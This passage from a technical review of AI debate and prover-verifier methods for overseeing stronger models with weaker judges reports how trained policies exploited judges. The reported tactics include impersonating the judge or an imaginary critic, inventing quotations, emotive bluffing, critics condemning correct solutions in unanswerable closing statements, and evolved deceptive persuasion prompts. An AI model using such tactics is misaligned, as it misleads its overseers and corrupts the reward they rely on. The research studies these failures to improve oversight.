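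| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% |

Using the unrounded figures, debate recovered this share of the gap between the other two:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The percentage is less precise than it sounds because its denominator depends on a single RLVR run. The share would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. Kenton and colleagues calculate a probability of more than 99.8% that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although they tend to succeed or fail together.

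The difference after accuracy peaked matters more. With a single persuader, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. Under debate, accuracy reached its peak more slowly and then stayed near it. The single persuader's 72.6% therefore depends on stopping training at the right moment, which would be hard without an answer key. The MCC also fell steadily for the single persuader but remained stable for much longer under debate.

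To see when learning levelled off, Kenton and colleagues matched generators against critics from slightly different points in training. The critic improved for about the first quarter of training and the generator for about the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of the cycling that Irving and colleagues had worried about. Accuracy levelled off at about the same point, and Kenton and colleagues do not know why it stayed below the RLVR result.

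Kenton and colleagues also found that skill at persuading a judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. With RLVR, the policy scored much better on its training problems than on the validation problems. The gap was much smaller when a judge provided the reward. Training on only a fifth of the problems widened the gap a lot for RLVR but only a little for the single persuader. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of problems, whereas each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a few exploitable problems in a training set could affect a policy's behaviour on many others.

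### What the models learned to write

The single persuader's tactics were blatant. It used authoritative language, took shortcuts, declared problems flawed and inserted commentary in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions included such impersonation 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

In one problem, a boss adds nine letters, numbered 1 to 9 in order, to the top of a pile during the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question is how many orders are possible for the letters typed after lunch. The generator assumed that letter 9 always arrives after letter 8 and is typed first after lunch. Each of the first seven letters is then either finished or still on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders.

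But letter 9 may have been typed before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the leftover letters. If *k* of the first seven letters are left over, letter 9 has *k* + 1 possible places in the order, or it is already done, which makes *k* + 2 possibilities. Adding *k* + 2 over all possible sets of leftovers gives 704.

The generator's solution later included remarks from an imaginary critic who could find no flaws and an imaginary judge who found the logic clean. The real judge then followed the same steps and approved the answer. The error was in an assumption that the judge also made, although none of the steps was wrong by itself.

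The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial. The judge's weights never changed, so something in the policy's solutions must have caused the change.

Under debate, the generator did not develop the same habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped or failed to justify, and this often persuaded the judge. It also learned to complain about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, but this won a few votes and seldom a majority.

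Two sample debates show the critic at its best and at its worst. In one, the generator calculated the minimum of an expression using a value that no permitted numbers could produce. The critic explained this in fewer than 100 words, and the judge checked the claim and rejected the answer. In the other, the generator solved a logarithm problem correctly, but the critic accused it of mishandling a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

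The critic often conceded early in training but rarely later. In most runs, it was instructed to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended only on the judge's votes against the generator. Critics with these instructions ended up behaving just like critics instructed to attack. Training also overrode instructions for the generator to give wrong answers.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

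Debate should help most when the judge cannot work out the answer alone. To test this, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to under 50 words. They compared a single persuader, a debate with one critique, and a debate in which the generator could also rebut the critique.

The judge was most robust with the rebuttal, less robust with the critique alone and least robust with the single persuader, and the generator's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the policy was almost as accurate as in ordinary debate with the stronger judge. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal didn't help the stronger judge, because the critique alone kept its verdicts stable.

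These gains came from hostile debates in which the critic relied mainly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution, claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capital letters. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. The generator's rebuttals used the same emphatic style and accused the critic of misconduct. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read.

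One explanation is that the two sides' bluster cancels out, leaving the judge to weigh the substance. Another is that the rebuttal keeps the critic from speaking last. The experiment both adds a turn and changes the final speaker, so its results are consistent with either explanation.

### Changes that did not help

Kenton and colleagues also looked for simpler ways to keep the policy from exploiting the judge. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and asked which was better, hoping that seeing a correct solution would help it recognize an incorrect one. The policy learned to exploit this comparison faster than the ordinary verdict, because the judge's preference depended partly on things other than correctness.

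Kenton and colleagues then asked the generator to write its solution as short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with the ordinary single persuader and then fell quickly. They speculate that the formatting rules took up capacity that the model needed for mathematics.

In preliminary experiments, neither debates that allowed draws nor debates with a frozen critic did better than the single persuader. Kenton and colleagues conclude from this that the critic must train with the generator. They give no figures for these runs, however, and their conclusion fits poorly with other researchers' experiments using best-of-N selection, in which optimising the critic added little.

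They then tested whether the critic was failing to spot errors or failing to communicate them. They froze the generator and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. One critic was rewarded for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this reasonably well. Another was rewarded when the frozen judge reached the right verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

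The model could therefore learn to recognise many errors, but it had difficulty getting the judge to act on them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may give too much weight to its initial judgment, or that its votes may be too noisy for the model to learn from. The judge's instructions may also contribute, because they require it to rule on the final answer. A flaw in the reasoning does not prove that the answer is wrong, so the judge may have to solve the problem again. In the prime-counting debate, by contrast, the judge only had to check one small number.

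One remedy for dishonest critics is to reward them for leading the judge to the correct answer. This reward requires questions with known answers, and even with those the critic learned slowly, which limits the remedy.

### A critic that turned the judge against correct answers

A concurrent experiment with open models gave more worrying results about the critic. Kenton and colleagues compare it with their own. The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The shorter form of debate had a solution and a critique. The longer form added a rebuttal by the generator and a closing statement by the critic, so the critic spoke last in both.

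Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate produced a more accurate generator than single-persuader training but a less accurate one than RLVR. When another copy of the Qwen model was the judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge was almost perfect at recognising correct solutions when training began.

The judge's verdicts became less accurate while the generator improved. In the longer debates, the Llama judge's agreement with the answer key fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge showed the same trend, but more gradually.

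Transcripts showed that the critic did this by condemning every solution in harsh, emotive terms, for example as incomplete or short of the standard for a proof, whether or not anything was wrong. In the longer debates, it often agreed with the solution in its first critique and then denounced it in the closing statement, when the generator could no longer reply.

The researchers present these results as an illustration and make no firm claim that one method is better. The curves come from a single random seed. The researchers spent more effort refining the instructions for debate than those for the single persuader, and they did not test a fixed critic, so the contribution of each part of the method is unknown. The debaters' instructions also included a note about seeking the truth, and the researchers did not test the runs without it.

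| | Kenton and colleagues | Open-model experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy at the start | Slightly less accurate than the judge | Near its limit on MATH without the cap on length |
| Length of a critique | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
| Last speaker | Critic, or generator in debates with a rebuttal | Critic |
| Debate runs | Four in the main comparison | One seed |
| Generator's accuracy | Higher peak than the single persuader | Higher than the single persuader with the weaker judge |
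| Judge's verdicts | Stable for much of training | Increasingly against correct solutions |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen policy could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think this is why the other team had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic that has little mathematics left to learn has more to gain from rhetoric.

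The length of the critiques may matter as much as the difficulty of the task. A limit of 768 tokens allows roughly 500 to 600 words, several times what Kenton and colleagues permitted. Their critics also dominated the debate when allowed to write at length. Neither experiment varied task difficulty and critique length separately, so both explanations remain possible.

### Why critics exploit the judge

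The critic's reward is 1 − *r* whether the solution is right or wrong. When the solution is wrong, the critic can do well by explaining the error. When the solution is right, an honest critic would confirm it and earn almost nothing, so the critic can do well only by misleading the judge. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor is in the same position.

The problem grows as the generator improves. If the generator is right half the time, the critic can make an honest attack in half the debates. If it is right 75% of the time, the critic can do so in only a quarter of them, and gets three times as much practice attacking correct solutions as exposing wrong ones.

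The critic also benefits from speaking second. In a post about their paper, Kenton and colleagues point out that the critic can tailor its attack to the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will survive any attack. The closing statements in the open-model experiment increased this advantage.

How much a critic's rhetoric harms the generator's training depends on the gap that remains between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 50 points. If the critic's rhetoric halves both rates, the gap is still 25 points. If the critic wins nearly every debate, so that the judge accepts 2% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones, the gap is one point and the generator has almost nothing to learn from.

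This arithmetic may explain the open-model result. The training algorithm compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that scored above their average. A critic that lowered all eight scores equally would not have changed which attempts were above average. The generator could therefore keep improving while the judge rejected most of its correct attempts, as long as the judge rejected a larger share of its incorrect ones.

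Possible fixes include penalising the critic when the generator can show that an objection is baseless, and having both sides write their final statements at the same time. It is unclear whether such rules would work or whether critics would find another weakness to exploit. Another option is to change the second player's job, as in prover-estimator debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models under that protocol, on reading tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

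### What word limits cost

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. The generator's accuracy collapsed. The researchers believe that a critic trained this way will exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse, and the runs had similar peak accuracy. The limit applied only to the text the judge could read, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. At 150 words, the critic was more aggressive, used more bold text and occasionally dominated the debate. Kenton and colleagues tested nothing between a 150-word limit and no limit, so the length at which training breaks down is unknown. It may be lower for a more persuasive critic or a weaker judge.

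A word limit prevents only one method of exploitation. The critics that invented quotations for the weakened judge did so within the limit. The limit may sometimes restrict honest critics more, because explaining a subtle error may take more words than inventing a quotation. Competition mathematics suits short critiques because one wrong line is often enough to invalidate a solution, but explaining a flaw in a research plan or a large program might take more than 150 words.

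Choosing the limit would also be difficult on a task without an answer key. If the critic won nearly every debate, it could be fooling the judge, or the generator's answers could be bad. Someone would have to check a sample of answers by hand to find out which.

### Does the critic's honesty matter?

Kenton and colleagues argue that most of the critic's behaviour is unimportant in itself, because after training the developer keeps only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the method can still work if the critic lies, as long as its attacks push the generator towards correct answers. A harsh critic is useful because the generator has to write a solution convincing enough to withstand its criticism.

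The accuracy figures support part of this argument. Generators improved in both mathematics experiments even though the critics bluffed, and they improved more than single persuaders did when the judge was weak. A developer who cares only about the first answer could reasonably accept a critic that bluffs.

The argument is weaker where the critic's lies affect the reward. When the judge rejects a correct solution, the generator learns to avoid whatever drew the critic's attack. It may learn to pad its solutions if the critic succeeds by calling them incomplete, or to avoid unusual methods if the critic succeeds against those. Neither change would lower measured accuracy, at least at first. The collapse without word limits shows that the critic's conduct can eventually destroy accuracy too.

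The model also keeps what it learned from writing the critic's words after those words are discarded. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the generator and the critic share weights, so the developer deploys the same model that practised inventing quotations. Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will prevent a model from learning to get around its supervisors in training, because such habits could spread to other situations. The critic's habits could spread in the same way. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor also invented more claims in settings where it had not trained, but Kenton and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on their model.

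Training the two roles as separate models would address this problem, since the developer could then delete the critic. It would also stop the two roles from interfering with each other's learning, which Kenton and colleagues mention as a possible drawback of their shared model. But it would roughly double the memory needed for the weights.

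## Debates judged or selected without retraining the debaters

Debate training is expensive, and every run mixes the effects of the debate's rules, the critic and the training algorithm. Researchers can separate these effects more cheaply without training the debaters. Some hold debates between people or unchanged models and compare the judge's verdicts under different rules. Others apply best-of-N selection to solutions and arguments, which shows the effect of selection without any learning.

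These designs can't reveal strategies that the model never writes, and they will usually miss rare ones. If an unchanged model uses some trick in one solution out of 1,000, a sample of 50 solutions has about a 5% chance of containing it. Over thousands of attempts in reinforcement learning, the model could produce the same trick, be rewarded for it and come to use it routinely. Selection also starts over on each question, so it cannot show whether a trick learned on one problem carries over to others.

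### Early debates about stories

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used people for every role in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about QuALITY stories, which are about 5,000 words long. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, even if it was wrong.

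The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between two answers. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the quotations. Adding the arguments did not clearly help, and in a later survey a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments.

The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the wrong ones. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, therefore added counter-arguments. It used the 16 best judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, 72.8% after also reading the arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant. Giving judges stronger incentives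 to abstain when unsure did not reveal a benefit either.

Judges in both studies could look at the story, if only briefly. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the story from the judges, who could learn about it only from the debaters. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single persuader defended an assigned answer. Kenton and colleagues (2026) note that the study did not find the same success with GPT-4 as the debater.

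In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Judges became more accurate as the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, partly by sampling several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge.

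This is encouraging, but hiding the story gives debate an advantage it lacks on many other tasks. Each quotation gives the judge new information, and the side with the true answer will often have better passages to quote. The benefit shrinks when the judge can read the story, which suggests that some of it comes from finding evidence rather than checking arguments.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. On every type of task, judges were more accurate with debate than with a single persuader assigned a side. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate improved accuracy when the judge couldn't see the source text but gave mixed results otherwise. More persuasive debaters still made the judge more accurate, though by less than in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

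Most of these studies also assigned the debaters their answers, so they can't show whether rewarding persuasion would improve a model's own answers.

### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closer to the training setting. A stronger model writes a solution, and a weaker judge that can see the whole problem decides whether the solution is correct. In debate, a critic first decides whether it agrees with the solution, and then both sides argue their positions. In the single-persuader comparison, the model that wrote the solution defends it without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids.

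They score the judge with macro-F1. For each of the two labels, "correct" and "wrong", F1 is

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Take the judge from the first section's example who rejects all 1,000 answers when 800 are wrong. Its accuracy is 80%, but its F1 is 0.89 for "wrong" and 0 for "correct", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

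The table shows how much debate raised macro-F1 compared with a single persuader, and how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, single persuader | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
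| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences are within the noise. In the first three pairs, debate lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points without making the judge reject many more correct ones. This is valuable for training, because accepting a wrong solution teaches the policy to write more solutions like it.

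Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is after reading the solution alone, and the judge must test the critic's claims itself instead of summarising them as testimony. Both conditions held in the three pairs that benefited, and neither held in the other two. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge did much less checking once a critic was present, so the critic's comments seem to have replaced the judge's own checks.

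A skilled critic can therefore fail to help the judge. In all five pairs, the debating model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this did not predict whether debate would help. The benefit depended on how much better the critic was than the judge. When the 122-billion-parameter model replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the judge's macro-F1 with a single persuader rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while its score in debate stayed at about 0.84. The gain from debate fell from 14 points to about 3, which supports this explanation.

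Adding a second independent persuader did not help the judge as a critic did. It brought no significant benefit with one Qwen pair and lowered the judge's score by nearly 6 points with the other. Rebuttals also made little difference. In the pairs where the critic helped, a single opening statement from the critic led to the same verdict as the full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Because the two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment can't show whether each is necessary. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so some other ability may explain the difference. The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, because the judge did better with the single persuader.

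The critic in this study was free to agree with a correct solution and got no reward for opposing one. The trained critics described in the previous section received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. A critic that passes the test of Elasky and colleagues before training could still fail it afterwards if it has learned to attack solutions it can identify as correct.

### Selecting solutions from a tree of arguments

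Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies the oversight of AI systems, used selection to imitate debate training in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026). The team measured whether the selected solutions were correct.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which came to more than 52,000 pieces of text and cost about $500. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model. It answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct, and the team used the probability of "yes" as the judge's belief that the solution was correct.

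The team could then calculate what any amount of selection would choose from this pool. Suppose a program draws *n* solutions at random from a pool of *N*, allowing repeats, and keeps the one with the highest score. If a solution's rank is *r*, with *N* the highest, then

chance of selection = (*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and 10 draws, the top solution has about an 18% chance of selection, and the bottom 25 together have about 0.1%. The calculation works backwards through the debate, first selecting rebuttals that raise the judge's belief in the solution, then critiques that lower it, and finally the solutions the judge believes most after the other side's reply. Because each selection has its own *n*, the team could strengthen the critic without strengthening the solver, or the reverse.

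Suppose a small tree has two solutions, A (wrong) and B (right), with two critiques of each. With no critique, the judge's belief is 0.95 for A and 0.90 for B. Choosing the best of two draws picks the higher-scoring solution three times out of four, so selecting by the judge's belief alone gives the right answer only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice.

The critiques can change which solution ranks higher. An ordinary critic is equally likely to use either critique, while a best-of-2 critic uses the more damaging one three times out of four. The table gives three made-up cases.

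| Belief in A after each critique | Belief in B after each critique | Average with ordinary critic | Average with best-of-2 critic | Effect of optimising the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 0.1 | 0.6 or 0.5 | A 0.45, B 0.55 | A 0.275, B 0.525 | None |
| 0.8 or 0.4 | 0.6 or 0.5 | A 0.60, B 0.55 | A 0.50, B 0.525 | Helps |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.9 or 0.2 | A 0.50, B 0.55 | A 0.45, B 0.375 | Harms |

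Whenever B has the higher average, selection finds the right answer 75% of the time. In the first case, the ordinary critic already achieves this, so a stronger critic adds nothing. In the second, only the stronger critic exposes A. In the third, the stronger critic more often uses a misleading attack on B.

### What selection did to accuracy

The main experiment used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), miniF2F-Lean (proofs that a computer can check), and ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier set of grid puzzles). To leave room for improvement, the team chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in more than 5% and at most 60% of attempts.

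On the programming problems, selecting solutions solely by the judge's approval raised that approval but lowered accuracy. On the ARC puzzles, the same procedure with the same judge raised accuracy by about 20 points.

Adding an ordinary critic made the judge stricter and raised accuracy on the programming and Lean tasks. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and ARC but lowered it on Lean. To check whether the debates helped only because they contained more text, the team let the solver think for as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on programming and ARC, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

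Optimising the critic or the rebuttal made almost no measurable difference to average accuracy on any of the three tasks. Results were similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 got right only some of the time. Letting the judge reason before answering raised accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise changed little.

Even so, Arcadia Alignment does not conclude that optimising the critic is useless. The estimates get noisier as selection gets stronger, because they depend on fewer critiques. In some settings accuracy was already close to its limit, so a better critic could barely raise it. The average also hides differences between questions. Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming problems, mostly by finding an input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the strongest critic could not find such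 an input, and optimising the critic lowered accuracy.

One of the helpful critiques is less sound than it looks. The problem asks how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree with *N* arms of length *M*, starting from the centre. The program used a formula guessed from a single example. A weak and a strong critique both tested the formula on two arms of length 1, where it gives 6. The weak critique's calculation also gave 6, and the judge's belief in the program was 0.59. The strong critique's calculation gave 4, which it called a definitive counterexample, and the judge's belief fell to 0.

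The correct number is 5. The first move reaches the end of one arm, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other end from there takes 3 more moves on average. The strong critique led to the right verdict because the program was wrong, but the critique's arithmetic was wrong too. Selection rewarded the critique for disagreeing with the program, and the judge's one-word answer doesn't show whether it checked the sum.

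### Does the critic have to be trained?

A frozen critic was enough to improve accuracy in Arcadia Alignment's experiment. This seems to conflict with the preliminary finding by Kenton and colleagues (2026) that a frozen critic did not help in reinforcement learning. Neither result has strong evidence behind it, since one was reported without figures and the other comes from 28 questions.

How strongly the solver is optimised may explain part of the conflict. Unlike best-of-20 selection, reinforcement learning gives a generator many training steps to learn what a frozen critic misses. An unchanged critic could therefore work well at first and fail later. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that optimising the critic may begin to matter only once the solver starts exploiting the ordinary critic.

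Arcadia's ordinary critic also averages each solution's score over 50 critiques, whereas each solution in the debate training of Kenton and colleagues receives only one. In the first case of the small tree, averaging always ranks the right solution above the wrong one. A single random critique of each would do so only half the time, because A beats B whenever it draws the weak critique. In a follow-up analysis posted with the study, extra critiques helped mainly through averaging, and choosing the most damaging ones added little except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

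Averaging many ordinary critiques and training a critic to write better ones may both produce a dependable score. If so, a critic with no further training could seem good enough in Arcadia's experiment but inadequate in a training run that samples it once per solution. Neither study tested this.

The critic's advantage over the judge may also matter. Arcadia paired Sonnet 4.6 with weaker judges, while the judge in the main mathematics experiment could reason at length and solved about two-thirds of the problems itself. According to Elasky and colleagues, a frozen critic would help such a judge only if it was clearly better than the judge at spotting errors. Kenton and colleagues do not report how good their frozen critics were. The tasks also differ, because one failing input can settle a dispute about a program, while a flaw in a mathematical argument doesn't prove that the final answer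 is wrong.

A fairer test would train the same generator against a frozen critic and against a critic that learns, with both critics starting from the same model. It would also vary the number of critiques per solution. Without such a test, the evidence supports using a critic but doesn't show when the critic needs training.

### Evolving instructions for persuasion or truth

Researchers can also search for better instructions to give a model without changing its weights. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) did this in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, using debates about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters played every role.

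The search began with 35 short instructions in seven families, such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One instruction told the debater to use logical deduction, and another told it to lie. In each of 20 generations, the instructions competed in debates. The program then generally discarded the lower-ranked half of each family and asked a language model to write new versions of the rest. One family of deliberately poor tactics served as a control, with the selection reversed.

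In the persuasion version, Reedi and colleagues rated each instruction by how often the debater using it won. In the truth version, they paired instructions into teams and rated them by how often the judge chose the right answer. They then measured the generalisation gap, which is the judge's accuracy on the questions used in the search minus its accuracy on new ones. A large positive gap suggests that the instructions suit the original questions better than new ones.

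The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for the smallest and largest sets of questions.

| Model | 3 questions, persuasion | 3 questions, truth | 100 questions, persuasion | 100 questions, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | −2.3 | 11.7 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 32 billion | 1.5 | 3.3 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| 72 billion | −7.1 | 2.6 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

The paper's headline figure is a gap up to 13.94% smaller for persuasion than for truth. It comes from the smallest model, whose gap was −2.27 points for persuasion and 11.67 points for truth. That search used only three questions and was tested on three new ones, so one unusually easy or hard question could have a large effect. With 100 questions, the same model's two gaps differed by 0.6 points, and the 32-billion-parameter model had a smaller gap for truth.

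Reedi and colleagues count persuasion as better in 10 of their 12 settings, treating a lower gap as better even when it is negative. But a negative gap means the judge did better on the new questions, perhaps only because those questions were easier. And a small gap doesn't imply high accuracy, because a judge that guesses at random has an expected gap of zero.

The two objectives are also likely to produce different gaps between accuracy on the original questions and accuracy on new ones. The truth version selects instructions by the judge's accuracy on the original questions, so it can overfit that measure, while the persuasion version has less opportunity to overfit the right answers because it never uses them. Accuracy on new questions is the more informative comparison, and persuasion often matched or exceeded truth on it. This result is useful because the persuasion objective needs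 no answer key, but it does not show that persuasion teaches more transferable reasoning.

The two versions also differed in more than their objective. The persuasion version ranked single instructions, and the model that rewrote them was told to make them more persuasive, while the truth version ranked pairs and the model was told to make them more truthful. Either difference could have affected how well the instructions worked on new questions.

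In one run with the 7-billion-parameter model and 10 questions, the instructions that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. This figure includes the deliberately poor tactics, so the correlation may be weaker among serious attempts to persuade.

Prompt evolution can uncover behaviour that ordinary sampling would miss, because a new instruction can make a rare tactic common. But it only redirects abilities the model already has, and it searches for tactics that someone can state in words. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so it can also reward small habits that no instruction describes. The experiment therefore cannot show that a model trained for persuasion would reason better, or that it would generalise in the same way. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that, in reinforcement learning, ways of fooling the judge can also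 carry over to new problems.

The most persuasive instructions were sometimes deceptive. In a run with the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 questions, the rationality family led for most of the search, but the deception family overtook it in the last two generations. In one example, the deception family's instructions evolved into long directions to claim unmatched expertise and invoke a broad consensus. To measure accuracy, Reedi and colleagues had two debaters follow the same instruction on opposite sides, so any advantage from bluffing was available to both. A single persuader would have no opponent to offset that advantage.

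## Explanations rewarded for helping a weaker model

When a persuader has no opponent to challenge its bluffs, the reward has to be designed so that bluffing doesn't earn it. Researchers have tried to do this by changing what the listener, usually a weaker model, must do before the persuader is rewarded.

Under an agreement reward, the explainer scores when the listener accepts its answer, as in ordinary single-persuader training. Under a right-answer reward, it scores when the listener reaches the correct answer. Under a discrimination reward, the listener sees both right and wrong solutions, and the explainer's score depends on whether the listener can tell them apart. Kenton and colleagues used a discrimination reward for their critic, which scored when it led the judge to the right verdict.

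Suppose the task is to simplify 13/39, and the explainer writes that the 3s cancel, leaving 1/9. The right answer is 1/3. The same trick happens to give the right answer for 16/64, where cancelling the 6s leaves 1/4. The table shows what the explainer earns if the listener accepts the trick both times.

| Reward | Cancelling the 3s in 13/39 | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Full | Full |
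| Right answer | None | Full |
| Discrimination | None, because the listener accepts right and wrong solutions alike | None, for the same reason |

The right-answer reward penalizes the trick only when it leads to a wrong answer. The discrimination reward penalizes it whether the answer is right or wrong, but only because the listener's examples include a case where the trick fails.

### Why the verifier should commit first

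If the explainer and the listener both learn, the outcome depends on which of them can adapt to the other. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies this in a game about yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly. The prover, a more capable model, earns one whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the right answer is no. The two therefore cooperate when the right answer is yes and compete when it is no.

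The game should produce a method of checking that is complete, meaning some prover can always convince the verifier that the answer is yes when it is, and sound, meaning no prover can convince the verifier that the answer is yes when it is no. Anil and colleagues have the players choose their strategies before seeing the question, and compare what happens when they choose in different orders.

| Who chooses a strategy first | Outcome |
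|---|---|
| The prover | The prover's messages reveal nothing about the answer |
| Both at once | A sound and complete method is stable, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover |
| The verifier | Every equilibrium is sound and complete |

If the verifier sees the question before choosing a strategy, the game fails regardless of the order in which the players move. In the theory, the verifier can then adopt the rule "answer yes" or "answer no", whichever is right for that question, without learning to check anything.

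When the prover goes first, its messages carry no useful information because of how it is rewarded. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to yes. If half of all questions have the answer yes and the messages reveal nothing, the verifier assigns yes a probability of 50% every time, and the loss is 0.69. If the messages lead the verifier to assign 80% on half the questions and 20% on the other half, the average loss rises to 0.92. A verifier that moves second will use any information it gets, so the prover does best to provide none. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor could gain from a partly informative investigation because the judge's verdict changed abruptly at a threshold, but a logarithmic reward has no such jump.

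A verifier that commits first needs a rule that works against whatever the prover learns to send. If a sound and complete rule is available, no other rule is better for the verifier, and the prover then has to supply valid proofs. The theorem assumes that such a rule exists.

In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a small picture contained a blue plus sign. It could examine only part of the picture, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look, and it learned to check that spot. When there was no blue plus, the prover sent it to the most similar patch, and the verifier rejected the claim.

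A verifier can reach high accuracy during training by relying on an accidental feature of the prover's messages that correlates with the right answer, so high accuracy alone would not have proved that this method was sound. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it. The verifier still rejected the false claims. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none of them, because its training had never required it to guard against false messages.

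### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues brought this game to written mathematics in 2024, using models from the GPT-4 family. They added 100,000 synthetic problems to GSM8K and split the collection in half, so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem. Training went in rounds:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, and half of them are correct.
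2. The researchers freeze the verifier and train the prover, also from its original weights, in its helpful and sneaky roles.
3. The new prover's solutions join the examples for the next verifier.

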